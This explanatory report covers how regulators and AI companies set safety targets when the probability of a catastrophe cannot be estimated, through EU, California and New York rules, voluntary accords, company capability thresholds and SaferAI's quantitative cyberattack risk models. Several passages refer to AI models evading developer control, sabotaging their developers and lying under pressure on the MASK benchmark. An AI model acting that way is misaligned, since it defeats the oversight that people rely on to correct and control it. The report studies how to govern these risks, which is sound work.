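# Qualitative and numerical safety targets when the probability of catastrophe cannot be estimated

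## What safety targets are and why some probabilities cannot be estimated

A safety target is a stated level of safety for a product or activity to reach. Numerical targets state a probability or a frequency. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from US aviation, where failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Qualitative targets are stated in words. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "no single failure shall cause loss of life".

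Numerical targets are easiest to apply where accidents are common enough to count. A road authority that wants fewer deaths at a junction can compare one year with the next. Such targets are much harder to apply to disasters that have happened rarely or never, because the numbers may rest on very little evidence. This problem has become urgent for governments because of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most capable systems in existence. Such systems might help someone build a biological weapon, or might escape human control, and there is no series of past cases from which to estimate how likely either event is. Regulators therefore have to decide what they can demand without knowing how likely the disaster is.

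### Risk as probability and severity

In safety work, risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. International standards bodies use this definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, their guide to safety standards, and both Koessler and colleagues and Ziosi and colleagues adopt it for AI. ISO 31000, a more general standard, defines risk more broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. In safety work, benefits are considered later, when somebody decides how much risk is worth accepting.

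Risk analysts still draw on an older and more detailed definition, Paté-Cornell (2025) among them. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, began by separating hazard from risk. A hazard is a source of danger. A risk includes the chance that the danger turns into harm. The ocean is a hazard to everyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in a liner. To analyse a risk, they wrote, is to answer three questions:

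1. What can go wrong?
2. How likely is it?
3. If it does happen, how bad would it be?

The answers make a table with one row for each accident scenario. Row *i* holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk *R* is the whole table:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing a million people with the certain death of one person a year, since both average one death a year. They preferred to keep probability and damage separate by drawing a curve that shows the probability of damage reaching or exceeding each level. Many regulators likewise set one limit for the death of an individual and another for accidents that kill many people. Even a perfect estimate would not settle what level of risk is acceptable, because these limits vary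 enormously between industries and countries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million years to one in a hundred billion.

An analyst can sometimes answer one of the three questions but not another. An engineer may know roughly how many people would drown if a dam burst, but have no good idea how likely it is to burst. Most of the difficulties discussed below concern the second question, though the first also causes problems.

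### Three demands that debates often merge

People who argue about "numbers" in safety rules may have any of three demands in mind.

- The regulator sets a numerical limit. The developer must estimate the risk, and may go ahead only if the estimate is below a fixed figure.
- The regulator requires a disclosed estimate with no limit attached. The developer must state its figure and explain where it came from, but no figure automatically stops the project.
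- The regulator requires neither. The rules instead prescribe precautions or tests, or set a standard in words.

A numerical limit is the most demanding of these, because somebody has to decide how much risk society should accept and because permission to proceed then depends on the estimate. Disclosure avoids that decision, at least for now, so an objection to limits may not apply to disclosure. The word "estimate" is also ambiguous, since some rules let a developer give one in words. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts a rating such as "moderate" or "critical" in place of a percentage.

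A regulator can be strict without asking for a probability, for example by requiring the best available technology whatever the calculated risk. In its draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also allows inspectors to concentrate on the severity of a hazard, rather than its probability, when the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain.

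### Goals and limits

A goal is a level to aim for, and a limit is a level whose breach has legal consequences. For example, ONR gives a legal limit of 20 millisieverts for the annual radiation dose of employees who work with radiation, and an objective of 1 millisievert. An employer whose workers receive 5 millisieverts a year is within the limit but still has a duty to reduce doses as far as is reasonably practicable.

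Some proposals for reactors have also paired an upper limit with a goal. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisory committee on reactor safety suggested such pairs in 1980, according to the commission's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. For delayed deaths from cancer, the upper limit was ten per ten billion kilowatt hours of electricity, and the goal was fewer than two.

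Whether a target is numerical is separate from whether it is binding. ONR's 1-millisievert objective is not a legal limit, while the British legal duty to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable contains no number. ONR contrasts duties of that sort, which rest on a test of reasonableness, with prescriptive duties such as a fixed dose limit. Published figures are easily mistaken for limits. ONR's *Consultation Document* (2026) proposes replacing "numerical targets" with "risk indicators" to clarify what the figures are for.

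### Randomness and ignorance

Uncertainty about an accident can come from chance or from lack of knowledge. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains the difference with a six-sided die. Suppose someone about to roll the die has seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those faces alone, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one of the six faces is certain to have a star, and the three hidden faces might all have stars too, so the probability could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6. Lohn calls the lowest value (1/6) Belief and the highest (4/6) Plausibility.

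When someone rolls a die with hidden faces, the uncertainty about how it will land is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness. The uncertainty about what the faces show is epistemic, meaning that it comes from ignorance. Turning the die over to look at its faces removes the ignorance, but nothing can remove the randomness from a fair roll. Most real cases involve both kinds of uncertainty. Break-ins to computer networks are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on them, so much of the remaining uncertainty is due to chance. Lohn argues that ignorance accounts for by far the larger part of the uncertainty about AI catastrophes.

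Kaplan and Garrick expressed ignorance within ordinary probability theory by distinguishing "frequency", how often an event would occur over many trials, from "probability", an analyst's degree of confidence. An analyst can be 90 percent confident that a certain accident happens less than once in ten thousand years, and spread the remaining confidence over higher frequencies. The wider the spread, the greater the analyst's ignorance. If the analyst reports only a single figure, readers cannot tell whether "one in ten thousand" came from decades of pump failure data or from a guess.

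### Five reasons why an estimate may fail

An estimate may be unreliable for at least five reasons: there is no accident record, the danger lies in design mistakes, the harm comes from deliberate attackers, the technology is new, or nobody has listed the accident as a possibility. All five can apply to the same technology.

Without an accident record, analysts have no frequency to measure. The NRC conceded in its 1986 safety policy that some uncertainties in its reactor calculations arose from "a direct lack of severe accident experience". Years without an accident are evidence of safety, but they do little to narrow down very small probabilities. If accidents occur at a constant rate of φ per year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−φT). If the rate were one in ten thousand years, a thousand reactor-years would pass without an accident about 90 percent of the time. If it were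 one in ten million, they would do so almost always. Analysts can therefore hardly distinguish the two rates from a clean record of that length, although one is a thousand times the other.

Parts wear out at different times, and an engineer who observes enough of them can measure the rate. Engineers call this random failure. A mistake in design or software causes systematic failure, which recurs whenever its trigger does. For example, a controller whose program mishandles leap days may work for years and then fail on 29 February, at the same moment as its identical backup. With no rate of wear to measure, the analyst would need the probability that the mistake exists and that its trigger will occur, but tests reveal only mistakes whose triggers someone thinks to try.

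Attackers choose their targets and change their plans when defences improve, so past frequencies are a poor guide to what they will do next. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a question that the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program put to insurers. Officials described a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, specifying the street corner and wind direction, and asked insurers to estimate their losses but not the probability of the attack. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission likewise leaves sabotage out of its safety goals for reactors.

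A new technology also lacks a record of ordinary operation. Analysts can sometimes estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but they need some experience with those parts. In 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that designers should reduce the probability of reactor accidents to "an acceptable minimum", but nobody could then calculate that probability. The commission instead made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about certain hypothetical accidents and relied on several independent layers of protection, an approach known as defence in depth. According to the NRC, no method for quantifying reactor safety existed until 1975.

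The last reason concerns the first of Kaplan and Garrick's questions, because an analyst cannot assign a probability to a scenario that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues explain that this is seldom a serious obstacle in medicine. Doctors may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they already know what liver damage looks like and how to test for it. The list of possible harms from frontier AI is incomplete, since users may find applications that the developer never foresaw. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can say what they are probabilities of.

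Kaplan and Garrick answered this objection, which they had met in the debate over nuclear power, by adding a row to the table for all "other" scenarios. They proposed to estimate its probability like any other, using at least the evidence that no such scenario has happened yet. This answer is sound, but its value depends on how long people have been watching. Even if unforeseen disasters came once a decade on average, three years would pass without one about 74 percent of the time. So for a technology that is only a few years old, the estimate for the "other" row depends mostly on the analyst's initial opinion. Garrick later named incompleteness as the criticism of quantitative risk analysis that stands out over all others.

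All five reasons apply to frontier AI, though not equally to every harm. Analysts can use past cases of ordinary cybercrime to try to estimate how much AI adds to it. Loss of control over an AI system has no relevant history, as Ziosi and colleagues note. Design mistakes are especially hard to assess because, according to Koessler and colleagues, people poorly understand how AI systems work and why they fail. The risk from weapons and cyberattacks also depends on attackers, and the knowledge needed to assess it is divided between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might misuse them. The technology also changes so fast that experience with one system may be a weak guide to the next.

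### What "cannot be estimated" means

People can still state a number in such cases. Kaplan and Garrick describe a blindfolded person drawing one coupon from a basket of 1,000, numbered 1 to 1,000. They define a probability of 0.632 as the confidence that person has in drawing number 632 or lower. Someone who is equally confident that a certain horse will win tomorrow can therefore say "0.632" and be understood, even though the race will happen only once. Kaplan and Garrick consider it a misunderstanding to say that data are too scarce for probability, because when data are scarce there is "nothing else one can do but use probability".

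A subjective probability is always available, so the claim that a probability "cannot be estimated" has to mean that no estimate can be well supported. A reasonable test of support is whether the evidence would bring competent people with different starting opinions close to the same figure. Kaplan and Garrick thought that two rational people with identical evidence must reach the same answer. So far, people have not reached similar figures for AI. Lohn cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.001 and a group of concerned participants put it at 0.25, which is 250 times as high. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics tended to distrust. New facts might narrow the gap, but part of it comes from a disagreement about what should count as evidence.

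People disagree about what regulators should do when a probability cannot be estimated. Some would require developers to state one anyway, with or without setting a limit on it. Others oppose this because they fear false precision, meaning a number stated more exactly than its evidence supports. Lohn would still ask experts for probabilities but would also ask how strong the evidence is on each side. Carpenter and colleagues want one group to write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of insurers to price them. Koessler and colleagues would have companies define risk thresholds, which are levels of estimated risk above which a developer must act or stop. However, they would rely mainly on capability thresholds, which trigger stronger safeguards once tests show that a system has a dangerous ability.

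## What frontier AI rules and company policies ask for in 2026

Neither of the two main sets of rules for frontier AI now in force, the European Union's and California's, requires developers to state the probability of a catastrophe as a number. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice must estimate probabilities, but they may do so in words. California requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish summaries, but lets them choose the form of the assessment. The US federal government relies on voluntary promises. In practice, most decisions depend on thresholds that companies set for themselves, and these mostly concern what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause a disaster.

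### The European Union's code of practice

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are broadly harms large enough to affect a whole society. One way to show compliance is to follow the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). Signing the code is optional, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

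A company that signs must list the risks, write scenarios for each, test the model and work out how the scenarios might unfold. It must then "estimate the probability and severity of harm". The estimate may be quantitative, qualitative or something in between. Besides the one-word ratings that Ziosi and colleagues noted, the drafters give two example grids, one pairing "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high" and the other pairing a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros.

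A company can therefore comply by reporting that a catastrophe is "unlikely". The measure attaches no percentage to the word, so one company could use it for a chance of one in ten and another for one in ten thousand. Signatories must use estimation methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". As numerical methods improve, the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, might argue that words no longer qualify, but the explicit permission to use words would make that argument hard to win.

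The company next decides whether each risk is acceptable, using criteria that it writes and justifies itself. For the kinds of risk that the *Code of Practice* names, the criteria must include measurable tiers of model capability. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so that the company plans safeguards before it needs them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies compare their risk estimates with these tiers. But the estimates describe harm, while a tier may describe only ability. No rule links a given probability to a given tier, so a company that rates an attack "unlikely" must still decide for itself whether that is unlikely enough.

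A compulsory safety margin partly makes up for this. It must allow for errors in the assessment, for abilities that improve afterwards and for users who get round the safeguards. A company might, for instance, treat a model as having reached a tier once its test scores come close. The drafters also mention the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as something to consider, which is difficult with verbal estimates because nobody can easily check whether "unlikely" was right.

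If the company finds a risk unacceptable, it may not proceed until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment, and it may have to recall a model already on the market. If it finds the risk acceptable, it must send the AI Office a report before release. The report, which the AI Office reviews, contains the risk estimates, a detailed justification for proceeding and the conditions that would invalidate that justification. The Commission can fine companies that breach the AI Act, but because there is no common risk limit, it would have to show that a company's reasoning was inadequate rather than that the risk exceeded a fixed level.

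The code comes closer to requiring numerical estimates of the pace of development than of harm. Companies must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions.

### California and New York

California's law, *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025), took effect at the start of 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The legislature defined a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm in a single incident. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage to property.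 The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion concern Kaplan and Garrick's third question, how bad the harm would be. Only the words "foreseeable and material" concern their second question, how likely it is, and the statute defines neither word. A court might decide that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic is material but the same chance of a billion-dollar theft is not. Courts may seldom have to decide this, because the law does not forbid releasing a model, however high the risk.

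A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it assesses models against them and what safeguards it applies. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. The developer chooses the thresholds, makes the assessment and decides whether to release the model. If it breaks its framework, fails to publish or report what the law requires, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

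Under the rule against misleading statements, a company could face a penalty if it published a risk of one in ten thousand while its own analysts believed the risk was one in a hundred. However, California exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a company can avoid the issue by giving no figure. State officials must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only those that determine which models and companies it covers.

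The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text uses California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word.

An earlier version would have been narrower because it required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That wording expressed a probability in words, apparently a high one. Few people would call a one-in-a-hundred chance of an engineered pandemic "probable", yet it would be among the gravest risks a developer could create. The phrase "foreseeable and material" can cover such a risk.

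New York is stricter than California in some respects. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and penalties can rise to $3 million for violations after the first. The legislature also created an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements. The office could perhaps require probability estimates without new legislation, although the act does not mention them.

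### Voluntary commitments

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that these controls work, hire an independent outsider to check them again, and have a board committee oversee all of this. As the article describes them, none of the layers includes a probability estimate or a level of risk that would stop a release. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding.

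*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies later agreed on. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

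The January standards cover controls, such as monitoring, but not the risk that remains once those controls are in place. An auditor could confirm that a company meets its own standards even if no one has decided whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. However, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could still lead to common limits.

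The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is more international but no more specific about risk. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed it on 9 November 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

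### Proposals for US legislation

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a stronger federal law in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers would have to assess risks and submit to outside testing, and the government could block dangerous training. Developers would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The waiting period needs no probability estimate, since it can apply to every such model, but officials would need some test for when to block training.

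In October 2026, Politico published the confidential text of a bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The bill used a qualitative test. The government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

"Imminent" describes when something will happen, not how likely it is. On a strict reading, the government would have to show that a catastrophe was about to occur. Few AI risks could meet that test before a model's release, since attackers might need months to turn its advice into a weapon. American courts have sometimes read the word more broadly. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the Supreme Court accepted that a danger can be imminent if the threat is "present now", even if people feel its effects only later. That case concerned a hazardous waste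 law, so a court would not have to read an AI law the same way.

Even on the broader reading, to block a model that might help make a biological weapon, the government would have to show that the model has the necessary knowledge, that its safeguards would not stop a determined user, and that somebody is likely to try. Tests can help establish the first two points, but the third depends on intelligence about attackers, which the government may not have or may not want to reveal in court. In a case about loss of control, the government would instead have to predict how the model would behave in conditions nobody has observed. The judge would have to form some view of the probability, even if nobody put a number on it.

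The bill would also place the burden of proof on the government, whereas the EU's code requires the company to justify its claim that a risk is acceptable. This difference matters most when nobody can show whether a risk is large or small. The government would then probably lose under the bill, while under the code the company should not proceed because it could not justify its claim.

### How companies use capability thresholds

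The laws leave the choice of thresholds to companies, so company policies determine much of what happens in practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all rely mainly on capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues propose that companies derive these thresholds from explicit levels of risk, but a company can also set them by judgement.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open up unprecedented new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm before it releases a model with High capability. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI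 judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework sets no probability threshold for that judgment.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines "critical capability levels" as points at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company runs early-warning tests meant to alert it before a model reaches one of these levels. If a model reaches one, its developers must write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for a stated use. A governance body within the company then decides whether the case is adequate.

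Anthropic sets a higher threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons than for help with known ones. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), it treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

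A company that uses capability thresholds does not have to estimate how many terrorists exist or what they intend. But once a model has crossed a threshold, somebody still has to judge how much risk remains after the safeguards, and companies generally express that judgement in words. For example, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6 assessed the risk that the model might act against its developers' wishes in ways that contribute to a catastrophe, and called it "very low but not negligible". Readers cannot tell from this whether Anthropic meant one in a hundred or one in a million.

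OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) described the evidence instead of the size of the risk. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for High capability as a precaution. A lack of definitive evidence is compatible with almost any probability, but OpenAI did not need a numerical estimate to take this precaution.

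### Why xAI's numerical limits are not limits on risk

xAI, now part of SpaceX, is unusual in attaching numbers to its release criteria. Under its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. A second limit uses MASK, a benchmark that measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The model must be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases.

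Each of these figures is a score on a set of test questions. To turn the first into the probability of an attack, an analyst would also need to know how many people will try, how persistent they will be, whether the model's answers are correct, and whether the attackers can manage the rest of the plan. A model that answered every restricted query might do little damage if its answers were useless. A model that refused 95 percent of them might still be dangerous in the hands of someone patient. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance of getting at least one answer in 20 attempts would be

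1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and attackers can do better than this by learning which wordings work.

The honesty limit is even further from a probability of harm. MASK first establishes what a model believes and then puts it in situations that give it a reason to lie. A model that lied in 45 percent of those situations would pass. That score does not measure how often the model lies in ordinary use, let alone how likely its lies are to cause a loss of control. The limits are still more practical than words such as "very low", because an outsider with access to the model and the same questions could check whether xAI had met them.

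The table compares the rules, commitments and proposals by whether they set a numerical limit on risk, require a disclosed probability estimate, or rely on other demands.

| Instrument | Numerical limit on risk | Disclosed probability estimate | Other demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (voluntary route to compliance) | No | Yes, to the AI Office, but words suffice | Company's own capability tiers, with a safety margin |
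| California's SB 53 (in force) | No | No | Published framework and summaries of assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | No | No | Much as in California, with faster incident reports |
| White House accord (voluntary) | No | No | Internal controls, audits and board oversight |
| Paris Call (voluntary) | No | No | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts |
| Amodei's outline (proposal) | Unspecified | Unspecified | Risk assessments, outside testing, power to block training |
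| Anthropic's circulated bill (proposal) | No; a court would decide whether a risk is "imminent" | Unspecified | Government must prove its case before blocking a model |
| Company frameworks | No; xAI limits test scores | No | Capability thresholds and safeguards |

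## The case for requiring probability estimates

A company that releases a model after calling its risk "very low" has accepted some risk on everyone else's behalf, and outsiders cannot tell how much. Advocates of mandatory probability estimates see this as the main fault of the current rules. SaferAI, a French non-profit, has made the argument in the most detail. It has also modelled AI-assisted cyberattacks to show that analysts can produce such estimates, though the ranges so far are very wide.

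### Every release accepts some risk

The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can show that a frontier model is free of risk, so anyone who decides to release one accepts some level of risk.
2. If the company does not state that level, outsiders cannot judge whether it is acceptable.
3. A company that states the level has to explain how it reached the figure. Others can then challenge its assumptions, compare it with other companies and correct it as evidence comes in.
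4. Regulators should therefore require companies to state it.

*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes a conversation that SaferAI's staff say they have often had. One person objects that a company's safeguards leave open a scenario that could kill more than a million people. The other puts the probability at about 5 percent and calls that acceptable, arguing that nobody can get it much lower and that holding back is at least as risky. More testing might narrow their disagreement about the probability, but it would not settle how much risk to accept. SaferAI argues that companies hide this disagreement when they set capability thresholds without explaining what risk the thresholds allow.

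A 5 percent chance of a million deaths means an expected 50,000 deaths. Few regulators would approve that without asking questions, but if the company had described the chance only as "low", they might not think to ask any.

SaferAI goes further and says that companies setting a capability threshold "are picking an implicit quantitative risk tolerance". This is too strong. The public faces some real level of risk whatever anyone believes about it, but a company may never have considered what level would make it stop, in which case it has no risk tolerance, even an implicit one. That doesn't excuse the company, and requiring it to state a figure would at least make it consider the question.

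Companies would need to use common definitions for their estimates to be comparable. If one company gives the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and another gives the chance of 10,000 deaths over a model's lifetime, nobody can tell from those figures which model is safer. A regulator could specify the harm and the period in advance. People could then also compare AI with better-understood dangers such as dam failures.

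Numerical estimates are easiest to correct when the harm they predict is frequent. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage from cyberattacks. If yearly losses then hardly change, the analysts know to review their assumptions. If they had predicted only that damage would rise "significantly", almost any outcome would have fitted. Estimates for engineered pandemics cannot be checked yearly in this way, because years without one do little to narrow down a very small probability.

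SaferAI suspects that some companies already estimate these probabilities but keep them private because numbers "seem unserious". It expects such estimates to be too low, since companies are racing one another and rely on a few experts whom outsiders cannot question. Publishing the estimates would give critics something to check, though companies would still have an incentive to understate risk.

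### Starting from a risk tolerance

Under SaferAI's proposal, a company first sets a risk tolerance, expressed as probability multiplied by severity. It then writes scenarios in which its model leads to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe each would be at different levels of capability. It uses these estimates to set capability thresholds and, for each threshold, the safeguards that would keep risk within the tolerance once a model crosses it. The company must then test its models often enough to notice when one crosses a threshold, and show that the safeguards work.

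SaferAI would give risk estimates more weight in decisions than Koessler and colleagues would. It argues that regulators could set a risk tolerance more easily than a list of dangerous capabilities, which would soon be out of date. A limit on deaths or economic damage could stay the same while companies revised their capability tests.

Multiplying probability by severity hides the difference between rare disasters and frequent small losses, as Kaplan and Garrick objected. Murray and colleagues' methodology avoids this problem by supporting statements of the form "an X percent chance of more than Y dollars of damage". A regulator could then set a much lower acceptable probability for the largest losses.

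### How test scores become estimates of damage

SaferAI chose cyberattacks for its first full application because they already cause measurable losses. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine types of attack, from amateur email fraud to espionage by states. For each, they estimated expected yearly damage *D* as a product of four quantities:

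D = N × A × P × H

Here *N* is the number of attackers, *A* the number of attempts each makes in a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *H* the damage from each success. *P* was calculated by dividing an attack into steps, such as gaining access to a network and spreading through it. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

The researchers first estimated the damage without AI, using incident reports, police records and data from security companies. They then estimated the effect of AI from two benchmarks and expert judgement, because the ideal method, experiments comparing real attackers with and without AI, is expensive and sometimes impossible. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered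 rewards. The researchers described a task to security experts and asked them to suppose that it was the hardest one a model could solve. The experts then estimated each quantity for attackers using that model.

An earlier pilot shows how much depends on this last judgement. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts about one step, in which a criminal gang creates and installs malicious software. They told the experts that gangs succeeded 25 percent of the time without AI. The experts thought that the models of the time would raise this to 30–35 percent, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65 percent.

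The pilot's experts worked in two groups, which drew different conclusions from the same evidence. One group thought a model that could solve hard puzzles would greatly help gangs with limited skills. The other thought neat puzzles had little to do with the messy work of a real attack. The sample was tiny, with only seven experts answering every question, and the researchers discarded answers from two who had misunderstood what was asked. Still, the researchers learned from the disagreement what to study next. A trial in which people attempt realistic attacks with and without AI might settle it, whereas more puzzles of the same kind would not.

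For the later study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two limits. They then discussed their reasons and estimated again. One scenario alone required 50 estimates from each person, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI capability. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented security experts. A computer then drew values at random from the estimated ranges, multiplied them, and repeated this many times to produce a range of possible losses.

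### A ransomware attack worked through

The scenario that the human experts assessed involves criminal gangs of about ten people. They break into small and medium-sized companies through flaws in web-facing software, steal data, encrypt the company's files and demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues reached their estimates without AI as follows:

- **Gangs:** They began with about 700 groups that use rented ransomware and narrowed these down by size, target and method to about 10. Their plausible range was 1 to 40.
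- **Attempts:** They chose 200 a year for each gang, within a range of 75 to 500. A calculation of how much work a gang could do suggested 150, while two less direct methods suggested 350 and 400.
- **Chance of success:** They multiplied the chances of success at each step, including 65 percent for spreading through the network and 80 percent for the final encryption. The result was 6.4 percent.
- **Damage:** They estimated $650,000 for recovery and an average of $165,000 for ransom, assuming that 30 percent of victims pay about $550,000. The total is roughly $0.8 million.

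The table compares this baseline with figures for attackers with AI. Those figures are invented for illustration and do not come from the study.

| Quantity | Without AI (published baseline) | With AI (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 250 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 10% |
| Successful attacks per year | 128 | 300 |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
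| Expected damage per year | $102 million | $240 million |

In this example, AI adds $138 million a year and multiplies the damage by about 2.3. The improvement at each step is small. Nine of the steps have uncertain outcomes, and an average success rate of about 74 percent per step gives an overall success rate of 6.4 percent. Raising the average to about 77 percent brings the overall rate to 10 percent.

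Because the formula is a product, a tenfold change in one quantity changes the result tenfold. Suppose there are really 100 gangs without AI and 120 with it. The damage is about $1 billion without AI and $2.4 billion with it, so AI adds about $1.4 billion instead of $138 million. A regulator with a limit of $500 million in added damage would approve the model on the original figures and reject it on the new ones. An error this large is quite possible, because the researchers' own range for the number of gangs runs from 1 to 40.

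The multiplier of 2.3 does not change in that case, because the same error affects both columns. An analyst may therefore have a reasonable idea of how much AI worsens an attack while knowing little about the total damage. But if AI attracts new criminals, so that 10 gangs become 120, the multiplier rises to 23. Whether AI will bring in many new attackers is one of the most important things to find out, and test scores provide little evidence about it.

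A company could use the same figures to work out from its risk tolerance how effective its safeguards must be. Suppose it will tolerate $50 million of added damage from this type of attack. If its safeguards deny the AI's help to a fraction *s* of attacks, the added damage falls to roughly (1 − *s*) × $138 million, so *s* must be at least 64 percent. The company would then have to show that its safeguards deny help to that share of attacks. Murray and colleagues left the effect of safeguards out of their models because determined attackers could get round the safeguards of the time.

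### What the nine models found

With the best AI systems of October 2025, expected damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose further for a hypothetical AI that could solve every benchmark task. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attacks, and in others it made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

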